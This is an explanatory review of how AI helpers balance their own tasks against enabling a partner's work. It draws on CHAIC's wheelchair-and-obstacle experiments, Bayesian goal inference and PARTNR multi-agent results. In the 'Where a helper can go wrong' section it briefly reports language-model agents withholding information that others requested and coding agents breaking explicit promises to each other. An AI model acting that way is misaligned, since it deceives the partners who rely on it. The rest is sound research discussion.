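# Helping a partner versus getting on with one's own work in AI assistants

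## The choice between doing the work and making the partner's work possible

AI assistants now share tasks with people and with other AI systems, as when a household robot tidies alongside its owner or two coding programs build software together. At any point, an assistant can either do part of the task itself or do something that lets its partner do part of it. In experiments with household robots, cooking games and language models, assistants often kept working on the task by themselves when briefly helping their partner would have got more done.

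Suppose a robot and a man in a wheelchair have to move ten boxes from around a house to the kitchen. A couch stands across the hallway, leaving a gap wide enough for the robot but not for the wheelchair. The robot can keep fetching boxes while the man waits, or it can first push the couch aside, which moves no boxes but lets the man help carry them. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of this scene, in which helpers that ran on language models often fetched objects and left the obstacles in place.

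### The terms

In this section, the helper is the AI agent whose choice is at issue, and the partner is whoever works with it. Setting a box down in the kitchen is direct progress, a step that advances the task by itself. Pushing the couch aside or holding a door open is an enabling action, which delivers nothing by itself but lets the partner make progress. An enabling action helps only if the partner makes use of it. If the man never comes down the hallway, the robot has moved the couch for nothing, whereas delivering a box would still have advanced the task. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup together. Passing onions across a counter is faster than fetching them separately, but only if the other player picks them up.

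Biswas and colleagues also define the idea precisely. They describe each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different agents form an interdependence when the earlier one makes true what the later one needs (in symbols, add(a_j) ⊆ pre(a_i), where agent j gives and agent i receives). They call the interdependence constructive if the object involved ends up where the goal puts it and does not merely travel back and forth. For example, the interdependence is constructive when the robot hands the man a box and he takes it to the kitchen. Taken literally, the definition would exclude the couch, since the goal does not mention where the couch should end up. A looser reading, which requires only that one agent's result is what the other needs and that the pair of actions serves the goal, covers both cases.

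*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) measures the value of help to the partner as the cost of the partner's plan without the helper minus the cost of the plan with the helper, and sets the cost to infinity where no plan exists. If the man could reach the boxes by a five-minute detour through the garden, and the clear hallway takes one minute, the help is worth four minutes, or 80% of the time he would otherwise have needed. If the hallway is the only way through, the help is worth infinitely much, because he couldn't reach the boxes without it. The formula leaves out the opportunity cost, which is the work of its own that the helper gives up in order to help. If moving the couch takes as long as two trips with a box each, the opportunity cost is two boxes.

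A policy is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to choose its next action. "Pick up the nearest box" is a policy, and a robot that follows it will never touch the couch. "Clear any doorway where the partner is waiting, then pick up the nearest box" is a different policy, and a robot that follows it will pick up fewer boxes early on.

Many learned policies are trained on a shared reward, a score that every member of the team receives equally for the team's result. Here the man and the robot might each get a point for every box that reaches the kitchen, whoever carried it. Moving the couch earns nothing at the time. Its benefit shows up later, mixed in with the points for all the other boxes. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) points out that a shared reward gives the agents a common objective but doesn't specify when, how or even whether they have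 to cooperate. If the layout of the house allows it, two agents that ignore each other can collect every point.

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a problem as k-agent solvable if some k of the available agents can solve it. A solvable problem requires cooperation if it is not 1-agent solvable, meaning no single agent can solve it alone. Otherwise cooperation is optional, and extra agents only make the work more efficient. For example, moving a wardrobe that takes two people to lift requires cooperation, but moving boxes that anyone can carry does not. In the simulated households of *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026), some kinds of object need both agents, and the agents can only find out which by trying to grasp them.

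Agents most obviously need to cooperate when their abilities differ, but Zhang and Kambhampati show that identical agents can need each other too. For example, if two rooms each need a box delivered and their doors lock behind whoever enters, one robot can deliver either box but not both, however capable it is. They also prove that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is, in general, as hard as planning itself.

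Under this definition, the task with the couch doesn't require cooperation. The man can do nothing until the couch moves, but the robot could bring in all ten boxes alone, given enough time. A deadline can change the answer. Molinghen and colleagues, who study agents crossing a grid of laser beams, say that a task requires cooperation within a time limit if every way of finishing in that time includes one agent helping another. The robot can ignore the man and still succeed if it has two hours, but perhaps not if it has only twenty minutes.

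Neglect of a partner is hardest to see where cooperation is optional, because the task gets done either way. Biswas and colleagues make this point about Overcooked kitchens in which either player can reach everything. One player can make the soup while the other stands idle, or the two can pass ingredients to each other, and the scores can be about the same. A person may even cover for an idle partner, so a team can score well even when one player helps very little.

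### Three situations

People speak of an assistant that "pursues its own objectives" instead of helping, and the phrase covers at least three different arrangements.

In the house with the couch, both agents share one goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts agents as sharing a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two teammates who win or lose together meet this test, but two contestants who both want the only prize do not, because each wants a different winner. When agents that share a goal still fall short of the best joint result, the report calls it miscoordination. The helper's "own objectives" here can only mean its own next step. It need not be selfish to neglect its partner, because every box it carries counts towards the shared goal. Making it care more about the boxes would not help either, since it has no other goal. It lacks either an accurate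 sense of which step serves that goal best or a policy that acts on that sense.

The situation is different when the helper and partner have assigned parts of a joint result. Suppose the helper is making dessert and the partner a roast, they share one oven, and the evening succeeds only if both dishes reach the table. The helper now has more of an objective of its own, but the dessert alone is worth nothing. If the helper uses the oven all afternoon, it can make a perfect dessert and still ruin dinner because the partner can't cook the roast. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar situation in software. Two coding agents each receive one feature to add to the same program, and neither can see the other's assignment. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The features are compatible by design, but in 77.3% of the tasks their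 separately written reference solutions conflict. The agents may redivide the work, and neither gets credit for completing only its assigned feature.

Some agents have separate tasks and share only a space. In *Courteous Anticipation*, Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026) simulated two home robots that received tasks one at a time, one robot mostly responsible for the kitchen and the other for the living room. The living-room robot has to clear a bowl off the TV stand. A planner that considers only the current task puts the bowl on the sofa, which is nearest. Leaving it on a dining table slightly further away, near the kitchen, saves the kitchen robot a trip later. The robots have their "own objectives" in the ordinary sense that each has different tasks and neither has been asked to do the other's.

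Talukder and colleagues compared three ways of planning. A myopic planner minimises the cost of the current task. A selfish planner adds the expected cost of the same robot's next task, and a courteous planner adds the expected cost of every robot's next task. Over 100 sequences of 20 tasks, the total cost was 10.4% lower with courteous planning than with myopic planning, and 4.5% lower than with selfish planning. So more than half of the saving came from robots preparing for their own next tasks, and the rest from considering the other robot's. The gaps widened to 20.5% and 6.7% in a simulated restaurant where a cook, a server and a cleaner each had abilities that the others lacked, so a dirty bowl left on the counter could block a robot that was unable to wash it.

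In one variation, Talukder and colleagues gave the cleaner no tasks of its own, only a small budget of effort to spend while the cook and the server were idle. It washed dishes that the cook would need, and the time taken fell from 507 to 263 seconds. A selfish planner in the same position would do nothing, since it has no future tasks to make easier. But the cleaner had no work of its own to give up, so it never faced the choice that the robot in the hallway faces.

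Real cases can fit more than one of these arrangements. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave each of ten language-model agents (programs in which a large language model repeatedly picks the next action) its own tasks and earnings, and instructed all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. The instruction gives them a shared goal, but an agent neither gains nor loses anything by sending a colleague information it needs. The paper calls this the instruction-utility gap. Identifying an agent's "own objectives" therefore requires looking at both its instructions and how it is scored.

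The field's terms do little to separate doing the work from making a partner's work possible. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) divides robotics into co-existence, co-operation and collaboration. Collaboration is the closest of the three, as when a person and a robot carry an object together. These categories are based on how closely the work is linked, not whose goal it serves. *CooperBench* uses "collaboration" for any work towards a shared goal and "cooperation" for something more demanding, which includes helping a teammate with something outside one's own responsibility.

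### Infants at the cabinet door

Children begin making other people's work possible before they can say much. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, showed 24 infants aged 18 months an adult struggling to finish an action. In one of the ten tasks, the adult wanted to put a pile of magazines into a cabinet but had no free hand and bumped into the closed doors. Opening the doors doesn't put the magazines away, so it is an enabling action in the sense above. In the control version, the adult bumped into the same doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet, where opening the doors would not help. The infants opened the doors significantly more often when it would help.

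The infants helped in six of the ten tasks by this standard, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They helped after 5.2 seconds on average, usually before the adult had looked at them or spoken, and they got no reward or praise. Three young chimpanzees, given similar tasks, fetched objects that a human was reaching for but did not reliably help with obstacles. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easier to recognize. When there is an obstacle, the helper has to work out what the other person would do if it were gone.

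The infants had little else to do, however, so the study is better evidence that they notice a need and are willing to meet it than that they would give up their own work. Later findings are mixed on whether children help less when helping takes effort or sacrifice. A review, *Why help others?*, reports an experiment in which toddlers helped no less when helping meant giving up the chance to play a game. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* describes another in which toddlers were less likely to help when the object to be carried was heavy. Children can also choose the wrong help. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) asked three-year-olds to help someone by moving one of two obstacles. The children did not favour the one that would shorten the person's path most,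 although they could tell who had helped when they watched others.

### Where a helper can go wrong

A robot that leaves the couch in the hallway may have failed at any of several points. It may have missed the need because it never detected that the man keeps turning back. It may have misjudged the need's value by counting the minutes it would take to move the couch but not the boxes the man would then carry. Perhaps its training never rewarded it for meeting such a need, because its score rose only for deliveries. The man may have asked it to move the couch and seen it go off for another box, much as some of the agents that Yadav and colleagues tested withheld information that others had requested. Or it may have agreed to clear the hallway and then not done so, while the man planned his afternoon around the promise; Khatua and colleagues observed coding agents breaking explicit promises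 to each other. In each case, the couch stays put and boxes keep arriving in the kitchen, so counting boxes alone cannot show which failure occurred.

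## The wheelchair experiment in which helpers left the path blocked

The couch in the hallway is a simplified version of a task in Constrained Human-AI Cooperation (CHAIC), a benchmark that Du and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In the task, a helper and a wheelchair user share a simulated house with obstacles between most of the rooms. With helpers that ran on language models, the pair delivered about six times as many objects as the wheelchair user did alone. The finding that these helpers often left the obstacles in place fits the published figures fairly well for one of the two language-model helpers and poorly for the other.

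### The house and the people in it

CHAIC runs in ThreeDWorld, a simulator with near-realistic graphics and physics. Each trial, or episode, has a helper and a partner, a program that stands in for a person with a physical limitation. The partner has to find certain objects and carry them to a goal location. Nobody tells the helper which objects the partner wants or what the partner can't do, so it has to work out both by watching. The helper receives colour and depth images from its own viewpoint, its own position and a list of what it is holding. The two cannot talk, because the only actions are moving, turning, picking things up, putting them down and waiting. An earlier version gave the helper the partner's whole action history, but reviewers at another conference found that unnatural, so Du and colleagues removed it.

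There are four kinds of partner with limitations:

- A child 1.2 metres tall can reach up to 1.5 metres.
- A wheelchair user can reach things between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor and cannot get past obstacles such as a couch.
- A person walking a bicycle moves slowly, has to park it before picking anything up, and has a child along who may run away.
- A frail person has a sixth of the normal strength.

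A partner that tries to lift or reach something beyond its limits may still succeed, with probability exp(−δ/α)/β, where δ is the amount by which the object exceeds the limit and α and β are constants. The further a cup is above the child's reach, the less likely the child is to get it. By contrast, the wheelchair user cannot pass an obstacle until the helper removes it, as Du and colleagues explain on their project page.

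Six of the eight tasks take place indoors. One of these has a partner without limitations, for comparison. Three involve the child, with the wanted objects, the containers or the goal location placed high up. Two involve the wheelchair user, one with the wanted objects on the ground and the other with obstacles between rooms. In one outdoor task, the person with the bicycle goes shopping, and in the other, the frail person loads five pieces of furniture onto a truck.

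An indoor episode has six to eight rooms, about ten objects to deliver and up to six containers. Each agent can hold two things at a time, and a container holds three objects, so an agent carrying a full container and one more object can bring four objects per trip. The episode ends when the pair has delivered everything or after 3,000 frames, the simulator's units of time (1,500 in the furniture task). Du and colleagues made 12 test episodes for each task, in different surroundings from the 12 they made for training.

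The partner follows hand-written rules. It explores until it finds something useful, then takes the nearest wanted object. While more than half the time is left, it looks for a container first. When it can carry no more, it heads for the goal location, and in the last quarter of the episode it immediately delivers whatever it is holding. These rules make the partner predictable, which makes helpers easier to compare, but they also mean the man in the wheelchair never points at the couch or looks annoyed. Du and colleagues list the partners' lack of variety as a limitation.

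### How the helpers chose what to do

Most of the helpers shared the same software for recognising objects, mapping the house and walking to a chosen place. They differed in how they picked the next step.

The random helper picked any valid plan. The rule-based helper followed nearly the same rules as the partner, but it didn't know which objects the partner wanted, so it chose among all of them. Its published rules cover exploring, finding containers, picking up and delivering, but not clearing an obstacle.

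The main language-model helper combined GPT-4 with what Du and colleagues call behaviour modelling. A video model first classified what the partner was doing, such as picking something up or failing to. The program then identified the object involved; for a pick-up, it assumed this was the object nearest the partner. GPT-4 received the result in a text prompt that covered the rules of the task, the helper's own situation and past actions, the partner's observed actions, the progress so far, the objects and their coordinates, and the available plans. GPT-4 chose a plan, and ordinary path-finding software carried it out. A second helper used GPT-4o with a similar prompt plus the last ten camera images.

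Du and colleagues print an example prompt from the shopping task, where the partner is called David. It gives GPT-4 the goal of inferring which objects David wants and helping him transport as many of them as possible. It also discourages long walks and instructs GPT-4 to get objects to the goal location early. The menu of actions lists exploring, turning around, following David or his child, picking up particular objects and delivering what the helper is holding. Du and colleagues do not print a menu for the obstacle task, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was given the option of clearing a path, or how that option was worded. If the rest of the obstacle-task prompt was similar, it described help mainly as carrying things.

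As an upper benchmark, Du and colleagues gave the rule-based helper the partner's true goal, perfect recognition of objects and the progress of the task. They call this version the oracle.

### The scores in the obstacle task

The main measure is the transport rate, the fraction of wanted objects that the helper and partner delivered between them. Efficiency improvement is the gain in transport rate from adding the helper, divided by the rate with the helper or the rate without it, whichever is larger. Goal inference accuracy is the fraction of the helper's deliveries that the partner wanted. A fourth measure, in an appendix, is the helper's share of everything the pair completed.

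| Helper | Transport rate | Efficiency improvement | Goal inference accuracy | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Random | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Rule-based | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 with behaviour modelling | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Oracle | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The wheelchair user scored 0.07 alone in this task, compared with 0.51 alone in the task with objects on the ground and no obstacles. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the obstacles probably explain most of the drop.

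Du and colleagues describe removing the obstacles first as a reasonable solution, but report that the language-model helpers often transported objects alone instead. They blame this for relatively bad performance in the task, though the performance was not clearly bad. GPT-4 scored 0.42 and the rule-based helper 0.44, a small difference given standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04. The only large gap is between GPT-4 and the oracle, which scored 0.60.

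Both language-model helpers scored higher than the rule-based one on efficiency improvement, and GPT-4 also scored higher than the oracle, although the oracle's team delivered far more. The formula probably explains this. Applied to the average transport rates, it gives (0.44 − 0.07)/0.44 = 0.84 for the rule-based helper and 0.83 for GPT-4. These are not the published values, so Du and colleagues presumably calculated the measure for each episode and then averaged. If the partner alone would have delivered nothing in an episode, the measure equals 1 whether the team delivers one object or ten. The partner alone delivered almost nothing in this task, so a high score mostly means that the team rarely delivered nothing, not that the helper made better use of its time.

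### Who carried the objects

The report of neglect comes from a short analysis of failures, which gives no count of how often it happened. The appendices don't record how many obstacles each helper removed, when it removed them or how long the partner waited, and their detailed examples of behaviour come from other tasks.

The helper's share of deliveries allows a rough check, though. Multiplying it by the transport rate gives the part of the wanted objects that the helper delivered, and the partner must have delivered the rest. Here are the results for an episode with ten wanted objects:

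| Helper | Delivered by the helper | Delivered by the partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7 |
| Random | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Rule-based | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 with behaviour modelling | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Oracle | 2.3 | 3.7 |

These are estimates, since a product of two averages need not equal the average of the products, and 12 episodes is a small sample. Still, the partner delivered more with every helper than alone, even with the random helper, which carried almost nothing useful itself. The wheelchair user cannot get past an obstacle, so the helpers must have cleared at least some obstacles. It is unclear how the rule-based helper did this, given its published rules.

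Du and colleagues' description, "transporting objects alone", seems fair for GPT-4 but strange for GPT-4o. By these estimates, GPT-4's partner delivered 2.3 objects, compared with 3.6 for the rule-based helper's partner, and GPT-4 made up most of the difference by carrying more itself. GPT-4o's partner did nearly as well as the rule-based helper's, and the weak point was GPT-4o's own carrying. Du and colleagues note elsewhere that GPT-4o sometimes kept following the partner and transported nothing.

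The helpers may instead have fallen short of the oracle because they didn't know what the partner wanted. More than half of the objects GPT-4 delivered were wrong, as were about two thirds of GPT-4o's. In their conference slides, *Human-AI Cooperation*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024) also single out goal inference as the measure on which helpers fell furthest short of the oracle.

The rule-based helper and the oracle follow the same rules, so comparing them shows the effect of better information. The oracle's team delivered about 1.6 more objects out of ten. The helper carried nearly all of the extra ones, and its partner did about equally well either way. This makes sense because a clear doorway helps the man in the wheelchair whether he is looking for apples or bread, and a helper can clear it without knowing which. The rule-based helper had the worst goal inference of all, and its partner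 still delivered 3.6 objects.

Most of GPT-4o's gap to the oracle is in what it carried itself, so poor goal inference could explain that part. It explains GPT-4's gap less well, because that gap is mostly in what its partner delivered. The two explanations aren't fully separate, because a helper that spends time fetching the wrong objects has less time to deal with obstacles. Du and colleagues could have tested this directly by giving GPT-4 the oracle's information and leaving the rest of the helper unchanged, but they gave that information only to the rule-based helper.

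### Whether GPT-4 could tell that the partner was stuck

GPT-4 may have left obstacles in place because nothing in its prompt made the problem obvious. The video model could label an action as picking something up, putting it on a surface or putting it in a container, each successful or not, or as moving, which it always treated as successful. None of these labels fits a man who rolls up to a couch and has to stop there. GPT-4 might have noticed that his last known position wasn't changing, but Du and colleagues found that the language models handled coordinates badly, often choosing a distant object over a nearer one of the same kind.

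GPT-4o received camera images, which could show the couch and the man behind it. That may be why its partner got more done, although the two helpers also ran on different models.

The video model classified 86% of clips correctly in validation, but Du and colleagues had discarded training clips in which less than 20% of the partner was visible. During a real episode, walls and distance often hid the partner. To get a better view, a helper has to follow the partner, which takes time away from carrying. Du and colleagues suggest that the language models were poor at balancing following and carrying.

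The shopping task measures a similar choice more directly. The printed prompt includes an instruction to follow the child if she runs away, and "follow child" is one of the actions GPT-4 can choose. Du and colleagues measured the fraction of frames in which the child was away from her parent. It was 0.38 with GPT-4 and 0.39 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.30 for the rule-based helper, 0.32 for the random one and 0.17 for the oracle. Yet GPT-4's team had a transport rate of 0.58, the best of any helper except the oracle. GPT-4 may sometimes have failed to see the child leave.

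Du and colleagues also tested two helpers that learned by trial and error. One used plain reinforcement learning, with a reward for transporting objects and for being close to the nearest wanted one, a penalty for invalid actions, and no specific reward for clearing a path. The other used the method of *Smart Help* (2024), which adds a model of the partner's goal and abilities. That model predicted goals with 93% accuracy, and one of its outputs was whether the partner used a wheelchair. In the obstacle task, the two helpers reached transport rates of only 0.11 and 0.13, against 0.08 for the partner alone in the same comparison. The reward may not explain these low rates, because both helpers had only 10,000 steps of training per task, due to the slow simulator, and both also did poorly in most of the other tasks.

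### How a team score hides neglect

GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the same transport rate, about 0.4, but divided the work very differently. With GPT-4, the helper and the partner each brought in about two objects out of ten. With GPT-4o, the partner brought in more than three and the helper less than one. The rate would also be about 0.4 if the helper delivered four objects while the partner waited behind the couch.

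The other measures in CHAIC don't solve this. Goal inference accuracy covers only objects the helper delivered, so a helper that cleared every doorway and carried nothing would have no score. Du and colleagues treat a larger share for the helper as better, which is reasonable when the partner is free to move, but in the obstacle task a helper could raise its share to 100% by leaving the partner stuck. A small share isn't proof of good help either, as the random helper shows.

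Other benchmarks have tried to measure help separately from the result. *Smart Help* has six measures that emphasise how much the helper contributed and whether its help was essential. *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of household tasks for several agents, scores each run separately on finishing the task and on the quality of coordination, so a team can do well on one and badly on the other. The most useful additions to CHAIC would be the time each obstacle moved and the number of frames the partner spent waiting.

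### The age of the results

Du and colleagues ran the main experiments between 28 May and 5 June 2024, so the models they tested are now two and a half years old. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the obstacle task. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses CHAIC but introduces new tests in which two robots carry one object together. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes wheelchair users and runs its tests partly in the same simulator, but it gives the helper a different task.

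*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) provides the closest comparison. It tested newer models on TDW-MAT, a related benchmark in which agents without physical limitations transport objects. One program it tested was CoELA, the framework Du and colleagues extended to build their GPT-4 helper. In one group of food-carrying tasks, CoELA delivered 79% of the objects with GPT-4o, 74% with Qwen3-32B and 62% with DeepSeek V3.2. A framework designed around reasoning about the other agent's beliefs delivered 84% to 87%, depending on the model. In those tasks, the program around the model mattered more than the choice of model. The same could well be true of helping the wheelchair user, since a better model would still have trouble helping him if its prompt didn't indicate that he was stuck.

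## Working out what the partner needs

A robot fetching boxes at one end of the house can't see a man waiting behind a couch at the other end. To learn that he is stuck, it has to stop delivering boxes and go watch him. If it never checks on him, it will deliver more boxes in the first few minutes but may leave him waiting all afternoon.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) grades robots by the information they already have about the partner and what they must still infer. A reactive robot has both the partner's goal and the partner's policy, meaning how the partner likes to pursue that goal, so it can work out directly what would help. In proactive collaboration, the robot has the goal but must infer the policy from the partner's past behaviour. In unprompted assistance, it has neither. The helpers in CHAIC also had to infer the partner's physical limitations, and most of what they delivered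 was unwanted.

### Inferring a goal from actions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) assume that the helper sees the state of the world and everything the partner does, and that only the partner's goal is hidden. The partner has one goal from a known list, such as eight recipes. The two take turns, and on its turn the helper can act or do nothing. It tries to minimise the expected total cost of both agents' actions until the partner reaches the goal.

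The helper starts with a probability for each goal and updates it after each of the partner's actions:

new P(g) = old P(g) × π(a | s, g) / Z

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a partner with goal g would take action a in situation s, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An action shifts the probabilities a lot if it suits one goal much better than the others, and leaves them unchanged if it suits every goal equally well.

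The formula needs a partner model, an estimate of how the partner would behave under each goal. Fern and colleagues start by assuming the partner is roughly sensible. They make the probability of an action proportional to exp(K × Q), where Q measures how good the action is for the goal and K sets how strongly the partner favours better actions. The helper then adjusts the estimate as it sees what this particular partner does.

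The same formula can handle limitations if each hypothesis combines a goal with a limitation. Suppose the man in the wheelchair may want either the boxes in the bedroom, which is beyond the couch, or something in the living room. The robot doesn't know which he wants or whether he can squeeze past the couch. It sees him roll into the hallway, which he would do with probability 0.8 if he wanted the boxes and 0.2 otherwise. He then stops at the couch, which has probability 0.9 if he wants the boxes and can't pass, 0.1 if he wants them and can pass, and 0.2 if he wants something in the living room.

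| Hypothesis | At first | After he enters the hallway | After he stops at the couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the bedroom boxes, can't pass | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Wants the bedroom boxes, can pass | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Wants something in the living room | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

For the first update, the robot multiplies 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. These add up to 0.50, so it divides each by 0.50. The second update works the same way.

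To choose an act, the helper estimates how good each option would be under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose moving the couch takes the robot two minutes, and saves the man four minutes if he is stuck and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 2 = −1 minute at first, −0.4 minutes once he enters the hallway, and about +1.3 minutes once he stops. The robot should therefore move the couch only once he stops.

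The example also shows how to work out whether watching is worth the time. When the man enters the hallway, the robot can stay to see what he does or leave to fetch a box. He has a 44% chance of stopping at the couch, in which case the robot gains about 1.3 minutes by moving it. If he doesn't stop, the robot leaves the couch alone and gains nothing. Watching therefore gains the robot 0.56 minutes on average, or about 34 seconds. If watching takes longer than that, the robot should fetch the box instead.

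Fern and colleagues' main rule for choosing acts leaves out this calculation. It values each act as though all doubt about the goal would disappear one step later, so learning about the goal adds nothing to an act's value. They argue that this is often good enough, because a person's first few actions tend to reveal the goal. That is more plausible in their setting, where the helper always sees what the person does, than in a house where it has to leave its own work to look.

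### What the assistant model achieved

Fern and colleagues tested the model on 12 graduate students in two simple computer games. In one, the player crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to enter each cell. The helper could open doors too. Two versions of the helper cut the player's actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and a helper given the goal would have cut them by 78%.

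In the other game, the player cooked one of eight dishes, and the two versions saved 64% and 54%. The version that saved 54% tended to wait until one recipe was far more likely than the rest, while the other acted sooner. Waiting for near-certainty may have reduced the savings more than occasional wrong guesses would.

Fern and colleagues also prove a limit on wrong guesses for cases like the game with the doors, where unneeded help does no harm and the player always accepts useful help. The helper offers the help most likely to suit the player's goal, given the goals still possible. Each time the player turns down an offer, the helper can rule out goals that account for at least half of the remaining probability. With 16 equally likely goals, the helper can guess wrong at most four times.

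The helpers in these games had no work of their own and never acted at the same time as the player. The list of goals was fixed, and the player kept one goal throughout. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues explain in a 2006 paper of the same title that they assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway.

Later work deals with such changes directly. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot also keeps a probability for each possible goal, but when the partner's actions stop fitting the likeliest one, it assumes the partner has switched goals and changes how it helps. A helper can also learn the partner's goal while it works. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) starts with steps that most recipes share, so the partner soon has to take a step that shows which recipe they are making.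 In a small case study, with a researcher as the partner, this approach took one extra step. A robot that only tried to reduce its uncertainty took seven, because it fetched ingredients that the recipe didn't need.

### Two language models slower than one

Planners that run on language models usually have no explicit probabilities, so they have to make any inferences about the partner in the text they generate. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a large set of household tasks for testing such planners. A robot and a human, both simulated, do chores like tidying up and setting tables in 60 simulated houses. In some tasks the order of the steps matters, and others include steps that only the human can do, such as washing dishes.

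In early results, adding a second agent slowed the work unless one copy of the model controlled both agents. With Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, a single agent took 2,519 simulator steps on average to finish a task. Two agents took 3,295 steps when each had its own copy of the model, and 2,298 when they shared one. All three arrangements succeeded in 73% or 74% of tasks. The agents with separate copies often repeated each other's work or moved things that the task didn't involve.

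Chang and colleagues also ran the tasks with 129 people, who needed fewer steps without a robot than with one. A person alone took 3,047 steps and two people together took 2,370, but a person with a robot that ran on the 70B model took 4,268. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained on successful runs, a person and robot took 3,443 steps, probably partly because that model generated its answers 8.6 times faster.

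### Seeing the partner, sharing knowledge and predicting

These results don't show what the agents were missing. An agent might duplicate work because it can't see what its partner is doing, because its record of where things are is out of date, or because it fails to think ahead. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated these possibilities on 1,000 PARTNR tasks. Each agent saw only what was in its own field of view, and the two could not send messages. Szlatincsán and colleagues then switched three aids on and off:

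- **Seeing the partner's state.** When both agents were in the same room, each received a short description of what the other was visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** When the agents were in the same room, their records of where objects were and what state they were in were synchronised, with no indication of who had seen what.
- **Predicting the partner's next action.** Each agent had to name what its partner would do next before it chose its own action.

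This gives eight combinations, each run with four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents in a pair used the same model. The table compares each aid alone with no aid. Wasted effort is the share of actions spent on unnecessary rearranging.

| Model | Wasted effort, without and with the partner's state | Steps, without and with shared knowledge | Success, without and with prediction |
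|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 62.3% → 58.5% | 4,214 → 4,914 | 60.9% → 55.0% |
| Llama 70B | 39.4% → 36.5% | 3,056 → 3,041 | 76.0% → 72.9% |
| Gemini | 44.3% → 33.0% | 4,118 → 3,081 | 80.4% → 76.0% |
| DeepSeek | 38.2% → 28.1% | 3,857 → 2,951 | 82.3% → 75.2% |

Every model wasted less effort when it could see its partner's state. Sharing object knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, but made almost no difference for Llama 70B and slowed Llama 8B down. Seeing the partner's state saved Gemini and DeepSeek nearly as many steps, so the two aids differ less clearly than in Szlatincsán and colleagues' summary, in which one improves quality and the other efficiency.

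Llama 8B may have struggled because objects appeared or moved in its records without any sign that the partner was dealing with them. It might then have gone after the same objects. With both aids on, it had its highest success rate, 62.3%, and its lowest number of steps. Szlatincsán and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it suggests that labelling shared information with its source would be an easy improvement.

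Better information about objects can't fix most of the duplication, because two agents that know where everything is can still both go for the same cup. When both Llama models had complete and current knowledge of every object, tasks took 43% fewer steps, but about nine tenths of the wasted effort remained.

### Why prediction made things worse

Szlatincsán and colleagues could compare results with and without prediction in 16 cases, one for each model and each combination of the other two aids. Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of them, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. The exception was Llama 8B with shared knowledge only, where the gain was small enough to be chance. Each configuration ran only once, so a single drop of two or three points is weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in 15 of 16 cases.

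The predictions were mostly wrong. Under the strictest scoring, the best planner correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action about 35% of the time. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch the plates may leave them, so nobody fetches them. The results fit this explanation. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents got in each other's way less, but they left more undone. For DeepSeek, the harm from prediction also shrank steadily as its predictions improved.

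The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a description of the partner's possible actions. The models could generate only 250 tokens (word fragments) per decision, and with prediction on, they had to fit their reasoning about both agents within that limit. Having less room to reason about their own next step might explain part of the drop.

The result is therefore evidence against making a language model commit to a single guess, but we can conclude much less from it about partner models in general. When the man in the wheelchair has just entered the hallway, two hypotheses each have a probability of 0.40. A robot that has to name one loses the information that the other is equally likely.

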